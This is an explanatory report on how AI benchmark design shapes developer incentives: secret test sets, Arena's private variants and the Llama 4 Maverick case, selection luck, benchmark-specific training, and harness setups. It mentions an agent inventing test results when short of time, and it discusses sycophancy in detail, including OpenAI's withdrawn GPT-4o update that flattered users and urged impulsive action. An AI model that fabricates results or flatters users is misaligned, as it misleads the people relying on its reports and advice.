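where B is the largest difference between any two models on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of weight that would have to move to turn the developer's probabilities into social relevance. It is 0 if the two match and 1 if they have nothing in common.

For example, suppose coding, writing and resistance to misuse matter equally, but the evaluator can test only coding and writing. If the evaluator announced this, the developer would gain nothing from work on misuse resistance. If the developer has to guess what will be tested, it might put the chances at 40% for coding, 40% for writing and 20% for misuse resistance. To make the three equal, about 13 percentage points would have to move to misuse resistance, so TV is 0.13 and the loss is at most 0.53B.

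The 4 in the formula is larger than it needs to be. Misplaced weight can add at most B to the loss on tasks that get too little weight and at most B on tasks that get too much, so 2B × TV is also a valid limit. In the example, that limits the loss to 0.27B.

### When this would help safety

The evaluator in the example never tests resistance to misuse. The developer works on this only because it overestimates what the evaluator can do. This overestimate could matter for safety, because a developer's own staff may find failures that no outsider has a test for. Suppose they discover that their agent sometimes invents test results when it runs out of time. If they think a secret test might catch this, they have an extra reason to fix it before release.

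Secrecy gives developers no such reason to fix a problem they haven't noticed. A developer who only weakly suspects that a problem will be tested may not work on it either. When the evaluator draws a single task, a 15% chance that it will be about safety affects the expected score as much as a published weight of 15%. In the earlier example with two equally able developers, neither did any safety work when its weight was below about 22%.

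For secrecy to broaden their work, developers also have to believe that the test might cover more than it does. They can often work out what an evaluator is able to test from its earlier papers, its staff and its sample questions.

The biggest practical obstacle is that private tests often hide the questions but not the subject. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, keeps the questions behind its leaderboard secret, but the 17 areas of law they cover are public. Developers can't memorise the answers, but they can still specialise in Thai law. To broaden effort in the way Truong and colleagues describe, an evaluator would have to hide which kinds of task count. Buyers then wouldn't know exactly what a score measured, at least until the evaluator revealed the tasks.

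### How a secret wears out

The organisers of a session at ICLR, a machine learning conference, argued that developers can't train on a private benchmark they have never seen. Over time, though, they can learn what it tends to reward.

Suppose the evaluator runs a new round every week and afterwards reveals which tasks it used. Truong and colleagues consider a developer whose initial beliefs match social relevance, and who updates them after each round. They prove that the loss is at most

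4B·m / (m + F)

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the number of tasks on society's list. With 1,000 tasks on the list and 10 revealed per round, m is 340 after 34 rounds, and the limit is 4B × 340/1,340, or just over B. But the loss can never exceed B, because no model beats another by more than that on any task. From then on, the formula tells us nothing.

| Rounds | Tasks revealed | Limit on the loss, using 4B | Limit on the loss, using 2B |
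|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.04B | 0.02B |
| 10 | 100 | 0.36B | 0.18B |
| 34 | 340 | 1.01B | 0.51B |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.00B | 1.00B |

The tighter limit stays informative for almost 100 rounds, so the 34 rounds are not a forecast of when secrecy stops working. Both limits also rest on a worst-case assumption about what the developer learns. If the evaluator's tasks were a fair sample of what matters, learning about them would do no harm. But the proof also treats the developer's initial beliefs as if they were based on 1,000 earlier observations, and a developer that changed its mind more readily could specialise much sooner.

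Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes scores noisier. If a model's results on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, a score based on one random task has a standard error of 20 points. The standard error falls to about 6 points with ten tasks and about 2 with 100. But with 100 tasks per round, the 4B limit stops being informative in the fourth round, and the standard error is still larger than the one-point gap at the top of October's Intelligence Index. Giving every model the same tasks would make comparisons less noisy, because an unusually easy or hard set would tend to shift all their scores in the same direction.

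Many evaluators also keep the tasks secret after scoring. This slows the leak of information about them but doesn't stop it, because a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep the changes that raise its score. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged this risk. Testing a closed model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, where the developer could record them.

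### Adding new kinds of task

LiveBench, a public benchmark, updates its tasks every month. But developers can still specialise if the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones. Truong and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators also change the mix of tasks.

In the model, the evaluator finds one gap in its test each round and is more likely to find larger gaps. It then moves a share ρ (rho) of the test's total weight to tasks around that gap. If ρ is 0.1, the original mix makes up less than half of the test after seven rounds, so what developers learned from old tests goes out of date. The limit on the loss eventually falls, but it doesn't reach zero because each correction covers only the area around one gap.

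Evaluators could find gaps by auditing which languages and skills their tests cover, or by collecting reports of failures from users. Such reports may work less well for misuse than for bad code, because a programmer knows which model wrote the faulty code, while a fraud victim may never learn that an AI model was involved.

Adding new kinds of task also takes time. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while researchers elsewhere were producing hundreds a year.

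The researchers tested their theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question draws on eight underlying skills. They then simulated an evaluator who knew only 90 tasks from a pool of 400, covering four of the skills. A simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills.

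However many of the 90 tasks the evaluator published, the developer had no reason to work on the other four skills. With a secret random test, the outcome got closer to the best possible one as the developer became aware of more skills and had more tasks to practise on.

Truong and colleagues also simulated 200 rounds of testing. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When ρ was 0.1 or 0.2, the loss rose at first and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely changed the mix. The researchers say many benchmarks work this way today.

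Their formula for the best number of tasks per round was less successful. It gave about 12 tasks when ρ was 0.1 and 10 when ρ was 0.01, whereas the best numbers in the simulation were 34 and 3. Choosing the wrong number did little harm in the faster case, but the formula is at best a rough guide.

Only the pattern of skills in this experiment came from real data. The developer was a program that maximised its expected score, so the results show how the theory works under its own assumptions, not how a company would respond to a secret test.

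### A simulated AI industry

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market over 40 months. Six fictional developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product. The market also has an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In one version, all decisions follow fixed rules. In the other, a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, plans for the developers, the regulator and the funders.

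The researchers compared a market where all 13 benchmarks were public with one where all were private. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. In the runs with a language model, secrecy narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

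The gaps changed because the private tests in the simulation weight skills differently from their public versions. For instance, the public clinical benchmark mostly rewards medical knowledge, while its private version gives more credit for general reasoning. The simulated developers are stronger at general reasoning, so their scores rise even though their models are no more useful to clinicians. When the researchers made the tests private without changing the weights, there was no consistent pattern.

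When developers followed fixed rules, secrecy hardly changed what they were good at. Scoring the same abilities with different weights accounted for 93–96% of the effect, and the change in safety ability was indistinguishable from zero. However, this is weak evidence against the theory of Truong and colleagues, because these developers couldn't tell whether a benchmark was private and so had no way to prepare for unknown tasks. The language models could tell, but the researchers didn't repeat this calculation for them.

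The results on safety spending are even less informative about secrecy, because Dave and colleagues don't compare spending between public and private tests. They report how average spending varied with the language model that did the planning, from about 20–24% of the budget with Claude Opus 4.6 to 26–30% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26–32% with GPT-5.5. In the version with fixed rules, developers spend more on safety after an incident, but this is an assumption the researchers wrote into the rules. After a critical incident, a developer moves 12 percentage points of its budget from research to safety, and the pressure to do so fades over the following months.

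The results also depend on whose satisfaction counts. If only customers who care most about safety count, secrecy has the opposite effect on four of the 13 benchmarks. It widens the gap on both coding benchmarks and on general capability, and narrows it on instruction following.

This simulation generates hypotheses and, as Dave and colleagues make clear, does not estimate the effect of secrecy on real developers. They set the benchmarks' weights by hand and used their own judgement to turn evidence about different professions into customers' needs. One hypothesis worth testing is that a private test can reward the wrong skill when its hidden questions don't match its public description.

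### Do hidden tests give more honest scores?

Another reason to keep tests private is that they can reveal when a public score overstates a model's ability. *NitiBench+* cites a study that rebuilt a public arithmetic benchmark with new, private questions and found that several model families did up to 13% worse on them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites another study that found a gap of up to 16 points between public and private scores, even after checking statistically that the two sets of questions were similar.

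*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that AI companies had optimised for with those on other benchmarks. The paper describes the average difference, 0.12 units on its capability scale, as small. But this average could hide large differences for particular models, and the paper didn't compare public tests with secret ones.

In a 2025 competition for AI agents, teams' public scores for carrying out tasks had a rank correlation of −0.13 with their hidden scores, according to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026). The paper concludes that the public scores were essentially uninformative. But the reported p-value of 0.71 implies only about ten teams, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible. In the planning part of the competition, public and hidden scores were positively correlated.

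### Objections to secrecy

Outsiders who can't see a test's questions can't check whether it measures what its name suggests. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that they find it harder to understand why a score changed.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) offers a partial reply, suggesting that evaluators publish their procedures but not the questions in current use. An evaluator could explain how it writes, checks and marks its questions. But a complete description would work against the aim of broadening effort, because developers could learn from it which tasks they could safely ignore. Independent auditors who agreed to keep the test confidential could check it without creating that problem.

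Secrecy can also create unequal access. A developer that funds or owns a test may know more about it than its rivals, and a small developer may have nothing similar to practise on. *NitiBench+* provides practice material by publishing a separate set of questions similar to the hidden ones. It also keeps 672 questions in reserve to replace the hidden ones if they leak. If a model does far better on the published questions than on the hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published ones.

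However, publishing similar questions makes specialising easier, and *LLM Olympiad* warns that developers may over-optimise for the task even when the final test is private. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) considers a different remedy, fine-tuning every model in the same way before scoring it.

The last objection is that the public has to trust the evaluator. Anyone can rerun a public test, but with a secret one, readers can't check that every model got the same questions or that no developer saw them early. The evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of the test in advance and the test itself after scoring. Outsiders could then check the marking and confirm that the questions hadn't changed, although this wouldn't rule out an early leak. Because each test would become public, the evaluator would also need a new one each time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out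 that this gets more expensive as models improve, because only scarce experts can write questions that are hard enough.

An evaluator could test whether secrecy broadens safety work by publishing a list of ten safety properties and announcing that next year's score would depend on three of them, chosen at random on the day of the test. It would measure all ten, along with some unlisted properties, before the announcement and again a year later. If models improved more on the listed properties, including the seven that weren't scored, than on the unlisted ones, that would suggest uncertainty had broadened developers' work. The list itself might draw attention to those properties, so the evaluator would ideally compare the results with those from a similar list that didn't affect any score. The experiment wouldn't cover problems that only the developer knows about, which are the ones that make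 the theory most interesting for safety.

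## How can a developer raise its score without a better model?

A private test set stops developers from memorising the answers, but they can still raise a score by testing many versions of a model and keeping the best result, entering a version that customers never get, training for the kind of question on the test, or choosing a more favourable setup.

Raising a score without improving the model uses staff and computing power that could have gone into ability or safety. Suppose a team can gain ten points through six months of research, or in two weeks by picking the best-scoring of many variants. Buyers can't tell which method produced the points, so a developer that cares about its score will take the shortcut first. If it then skips the research, the shortcut might free some staff for safety. But if its rivals take the same shortcut, the rankings don't change, and all of them still need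 the research to get ahead.

### A model that customers couldn't get

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Testers soon noticed that the Maverick on Arena was a different version, named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules didn't match what Arena expected. Arena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to its leaderboard.

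Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise online pointed out that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. Meta also faced the more serious accusation that it had trained on benchmark test sets. Its vice-president for generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, called that "simply not true", according to *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026).

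AINews reported that the downloadable version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when Arena scored it. Voters may well have preferred the experimental version, since Meta had tuned it to please them, but its score gave customers little information about the model they could download.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The practice behind the three-week argument about one model was not rare. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. Its data covered 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

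To find unreleased models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

These counts are approximate because a model can give the wrong answer about who made it. The period also covered the run-up to Llama 4's release, so developers without a launch that spring may look less active than they usually were.

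A developer that tests 27 variants can release the one with the highest score. That variant's lead may come partly from voters' real preference for it and partly from luck.

### How much luck is worth

To see the effect of luck alone, suppose all the variants are identical and each score has a normally distributed error. On average, the higher of two scores is then too high by 0.56 standard errors, the highest of ten by 1.54, and the highest of 27 by 2.00.

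| Identical variants tested | Expected excess with a standard error of 10 points | Expected excess with a standard error of 5.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 8.6 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 12.6 |

Both standard errors are realistic for Arena. Claude Fable 5.1 has an interval of plus or minus 11 points from 2,906 votes, which implies a standard error of 5.6. With about 900 votes, the standard error would have been 10.

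Arena replied to Singh and colleagues with its own estimate, a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 12.6 in the table, so the size of the gain from luck is fairly clear.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, though their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Luck alone would add 50 points with 20 variants only if the standard error were about 27, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences that the researchers assumed between variants. Arena makes this objection in *Feedback on Figure 7*, and it seems right.

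Arena also points out that the advantage from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. Suppose the winning variant has 1,000 private votes and a score 20 points too high. If Arena keeps those votes, the excess falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and to 2 points after 9,000. If Arena discards them, the excess disappears at once. Arena's policy doesn't specify whether it keeps the private votes.

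A temporary lead can still be valuable, given how quickly Zhang and colleagues found that new models lose their share of revenue.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. With intervals that wide, identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time. The overlap doesn't undermine the experiment, because a developer that can publish the higher score benefits from ordinary noise.

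The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring one.

### Choosing the variant that voters prefer

Arena sees no problem with choosing between versions that really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7* says that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

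The model voters like most may not be the best in other ways. Suppose 27 variants differ in both their appeal to voters and their safety. If the two qualities are unrelated, the voters' favourite will be average in safety, whereas the safest variant will be about two standard deviations above average. If the correlation is −0.5, the voters' favourite will be about one standard deviation less safe than average.

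The developer could end up with a less safe model this way without cutting its safety budget. To find out whether this happens, a researcher would need safety results for the variants that developers tested and rejected, and developers rarely have a reason to publish those.

### What developers learn from Arena's users

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every request users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Cohere's share of requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

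Old requests help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the requests that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. The researchers then compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

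| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings agree closely with Arena's, but they might agree less closely for models trained specifically on Arena data.

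The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a model with Arena-style requests, but weaker evidence that the improvement is useless elsewhere. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model could become more helpful to ordinary users without doing better on those. In a fairer test, people who don't use Arena would compare the three copies on their own work.

### Arena's other replies and its new rules

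The remaining disagreements are mostly about fairness. Arena objected to a claim that open-source models received only 8.8% of the data, because the figure left out models with open weights, such as Llama. By its own count, open models received 40.9%. Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

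Arena denied that its private testing favoured large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But a smaller laboratory gains nothing from this rule if it doesn't know about it, and it may have only one or two variants to test.

Arena also denied that the policy was secret, noting that it had published its rules in March 2024. LMSYS (2024) did limit the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. But Arena promised in its reply to "explicitly state" in future that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the old rules hadn't made this clear.

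In an earlier reply on X, Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison found this disappointing because a developer could still choose which model to release based on its score. He added that hiding the other scores deprives the community of useful information about how well developers are doing.

Arena has since changed several rules. Under an earlier policy, Arena treated a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for every released model that it had first tested anonymously.

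Arena's rules also cover cases like Maverick's. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can retest the model.

Singh and colleagues had made five main recommendations, and Arena has clearly adopted only one:

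| Recommendation | Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Only the developer sees the results |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No number, only "our system's constraints" |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Roughly equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
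| List all retired models | A public list |

Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena had officially retired only 47. A retired model's score reflects the requests users sent while it was still in battles. If users later ask for more coding or more Russian, no new battles test how well the model handles those requests.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy that also covers agent tests, still sets no numerical limit and keeps private results unpublished.

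### Submitting copies in public

Even without private testing, a developer can gain from entering copies of a model in the public table, because each copy has its own chance of a lucky score. Each copy is also a new competitor, and the votes it collects can slightly help or hurt the developer's other models. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small when there are many models and votes, so the developer still benefits from copying a model that might come first.

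If ten developers each enter one model and the models are equally good, each developer has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters its model five times, there are 14 entries and its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

To estimate the gains on Arena, the researchers treated its scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores and simulated votes for up to five extra copies of each model. On the coding table and two other specialised tables, one extra copy raised some models by around eight places on average. These tables had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models and many models with similar scores. The gains were much smaller on the main text table and for the very best models.

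Under a proposed remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer would rank its own models. If a model scored higher than one its developer had ranked above it, Arena would lower the higher score to match the other.

Suppose two copies are each equally likely to score 1490 or 1510. At least one of them scores 1510 three times out of four, so the better score averages 1505. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the developer has to name its better copy before seeing the votes, and the other copy can't finish above it. The developer's best score is therefore always the named copy's, which averages 1500, the same as if it had submitted only one copy.

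If developers rank their models correctly, the largest error in the scores can't increase. In the simulations, the method removed almost all the gain from copying and made the overall ranking more accurate, unless the developers' own rankings were very wrong.

A developer might misreport how its own models rank, though. Suppose it has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one that could come first among open models. If it ranks them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model would also lower the open model's score. Hays and colleagues show that applying the correction separately within each table removes this incentive. In another version, Arena would ignore the developer's ranking of two models once the votes clearly separated them.

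A developer could still add copies one at a time, ranking each new one above the last, until one scored well by chance. Arena would need to prevent this before using the method. The method also doesn't stop a developer from choosing a different variant for its appeal to voters, since that variant isn't a copy.

Arenas are also open to dishonest voting. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that changing less than 1% of votes, if they are carefully chosen, can replace the top-ranked model.

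### A race that doesn't settle

Lucky votes have less effect on benchmarks with fixed answers, but developers can train specifically for these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues study developers that are rewarded for their rank and can invest in training that raises their score on one benchmark without improving the model more broadly.

Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place is worth 4. Without special training, model A scores 80 and model B scores 79. Each extra point costs 1.

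B can gain 6 by spending slightly more than 1 to overtake A, so it does. The two keep overtaking each other until A reaches 85. B would then have to spend more than 6 to get ahead, so it gives up and goes back to 79. A no longer needs the extra training either, but if it returns to 80, B has a reason to overtake it again. No pair of plans is stable, and all the training goes into raising a benchmark score.

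Chen and colleagues prove that a stable outcome exists only if, at every rank, overtaking the next model costs at least as much as the higher rank is worth. In that outcome, no developer trains specifically for the benchmark, and the ranking matches the models' underlying ability. They conclude that current benchmarks generally have no stable outcome.

That conclusion depends on how much developers value each place on the leaderboard, which the researchers didn't measure. It's most plausible when scores are close and first place is worth far more than second. The proof also covers only plans that don't involve chance.

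The proposed remedy is for the evaluator to fine-tune every model on the same task data before scoring it. Training has diminishing returns, so any further task-specific training then raises the score much less. In the example, the evaluator's training might raise A's score to 95 and B's to 92, and each further point might cost 10. B would then have to spend at least 30 to gain 6, so it wouldn't bother.

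The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to. Without tuning by the evaluator, the model closest to overtaking a larger one needed 18 extra training steps of eight examples each. After the evaluator tuned every model for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 more steps.

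That is about 3 million examples. This estimate comes from curves fitted to the results, so it shows that overtaking came to require a very large number of examples, but the exact number is uncertain.

Tuning every model also costs the evaluator money, and it requires developers of closed models to let outsiders fine-tune them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score partly reflects how well a model adapts during the evaluation. This could be a serious problem for safety, because fine-tuning may change how a model responds to harmful requests. An evaluator would therefore have to test safety on the version that customers use.

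### One ability or several?

The theory assumes each model has a single underlying ability. Chen and colleagues support this with earlier research, partly by the same team. That research found that tuning every model before testing made rankings more consistent across benchmarks, and that one general factor explained most of the remaining differences. Their own case study can't test the assumption because it uses only one family of models and takes size as the measure of ability.

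Other evidence suggests that models have lasting specialities. Different models lead different tests in the Intelligence Index, and Raman and colleagues found that some developers' strengths and weaknesses on Arena persisted throughout their study. But some of these differences may come from uneven preparation for the tests, which tuning would remove. A researcher could test this by tuning leading models from several developers on the same coding, writing and maths data, then checking whether their specialities remain.

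The theory could still hold if they did. Chen and colleagues note that one can describe a model by several abilities, weighted by how much a benchmark draws on each. But the proof also assumes that closing the gap never gets easier for a weaker model as the target score rises. That assumption might fail if the weaker model learned unusually fast in one subject. And a ranking that correctly reflected the abilities behind a coding test would still be little evidence of honesty or resistance to misuse.

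### How many tasks does it take?

A composite score should be harder to raise artificially, because a developer has to prepare for more than one task. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model first. They did this for each of 22 models with results on MMLU and each of 4,507 models with results on another collection of tasks, BIG-Bench Hard.

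| How the benchmark combines tasks | Tasks needed by the median model, MMLU (57 subjects) | Tasks needed by the median model, BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks won against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Average scores are easier to exploit than average win rates because a very large improvement on one task counts in full. A model that goes from 40% to 100% on a task adds 60 points to its total, even if most of its rivals were already at 90%. Under an average win rate, the model gains only from the rivals it overtakes on that task, so it has to win on many tasks.

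These figures are for a typical model, and a model near the top needs to train on fewer tasks to come first. With MMLU models ranked by average score, three of the 22 (14%) could come first by training on five subjects or fewer, including the leader, which needs none. With average win rates, only the leader (5%) qualifies.

The researchers assume that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and doesn't hurt performance on other tasks, which makes cheating look easier than it is. But training on one subject may improve performance on related ones, which would reduce the number of tasks a developer needs to train on.

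Win rates have disadvantages too. They change when other models join or leave the leaderboard. According to Gordienko and colleagues, this is one reason HELM's organisers used average scores for a new version in 2025. Win rates can also favour all-rounders over specialists, as in Donahue and Raghavan's work. An evaluator that wants to reward specialists may therefore have to accept a score that is easier to exploit, or spend more on detecting models trained on its tasks.

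### The setup around the model

A developer can also get a higher score from the same model by changing the instructions, tools and software around it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. ARC Prize verified the 100% result, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

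The choice of setup can also change which model is ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). That beat GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the same setup, but Fable would be 21 points behind in a table of each model's best published result.

When customers can use an adapted setup too, its higher score may be a better guide to what they will get. Otherwise, the developer has spent money on a result that nobody else can benefit from, much as Meta did with the experimental Maverick. A leaderboard could accept adapted setups only when developers make them available to customers, and show the standard result beside the adapted one.

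## What have votes and accuracy scores rewarded besides ability?

Lucky copies and special setups raise a score without changing the model that customers use. A scoring rule can also encourage developers to build a worse model if it rewards a trait that harms users. Two such traits matter for safety. Votes can reward flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear even when the users are wrong. Accuracy scores reward confident guessing, where a model makes up an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't have one.

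### What voters notice

Arena voters who ask about an unfamiliar subject may not know which answer is correct, but they can see which is longer, neater or friendlier. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Tone affects votes too. For Arena's 2025 analysis, *Sentiment Control*, a Google model labelled the tone of the answers in each conversation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That equals a lead of about 100 points on Arena's scale, four times the gap between first and twentieth place in September 2026. A positive tone still helped when Arena accounted for which models wrote the answers, though part of the 100-point advantage could arise because better models also write more positive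 answers.

*ELEPHANT*, a study of sycophancy, described moral conflicts to models from each side in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told both sides that they were in the right. The study also found that preference datasets, which record people's choices between answers, reward this kind of behaviour. Developers use such datasets in training, so they could make a model more flattering without intending to.

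### Arena's style adjustment

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a way to separate the effect of an answer's style from the rest of its appeal. They added style features to Arena's Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Here a and b are the qualities of the two models, each z is a difference in style between their answers, and each γ (gamma) is how strongly that difference sways voters. The original version used four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each one,

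z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

Suppose two models are equally good, but A writes 600 tokens where B writes 200, so z is 0.5. If γ for length is also 0.5 (an invented figure), A wins 56% of the votes. The ordinary ranking would put A about 43 points ahead, while the adjusted one would rate the models equally because A's whole lead comes from length. The computer can estimate γ because the same model writes long answers to some requests and short ones to others.

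After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect.

When Arena began adjusting its scores for tone and emoji in 2025, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Meta had tuned that version of Maverick to please voters, so the tuning probably worked partly by making the model's manner more appealing. Other arenas make similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes one for length, formatting and loading time.

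### What the adjustment can't remove

If γ is accurate, a developer gains nothing in the adjusted ranking by padding its model's answers. But the votes come from ordinary use rather than an experiment that varied length at random. Li and colleagues point out that some things, such as working through a problem step by step, make an answer both longer and better. The adjustment may then remove credit that a model earned by being thorough.

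A ranking that discounts length too heavily could discourage careful corrections and make answers less factually reliable. The Decoder reports that in tests with the Phare benchmark, asking for brief answers reduced some models' resistance to making things up by as much as 20%, largely because properly refuting a false claim often takes some explanation.

Flattery is harder to remove because it can leave the style unchanged. Suppose a user asks about a flawed business plan. One answer calls the plan promising and the other explains the flaw. Both are polite, 300 words long and formatted alike, so every z is zero. If the user prefers the praise, the flattering model's adjusted score rises as if its answer were better. Arena could add a feature for agreeing with the user, but agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and many voters can't judge whether they are.

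### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of user approval making a model more flattering comes from OpenAI. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals when it trains a model with reinforcement learning, and that their relative weights shape the result. In the update that went wrong, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

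OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and its other tests generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

This account blames user feedback and OpenAI's own testing, and never mentions Arena or any other leaderboard. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case is strong evidence that optimising for users' approval can produce flattery, but no evidence that OpenAI was trying to climb a leaderboard.

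OpenAI's experience is still relevant to arenas because its trials with users can include side-by-side preferences, which Arena also collects, and developers can train on Arena's data. Arena voters may have even less chance than regular ChatGPT users to discover that flattering advice was bad, since they vote right after the answer.

Neither OpenAI nor public leaderboards had measured sycophancy. OpenAI promised to test for it before future releases, and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for those two problems mostly to track progress.

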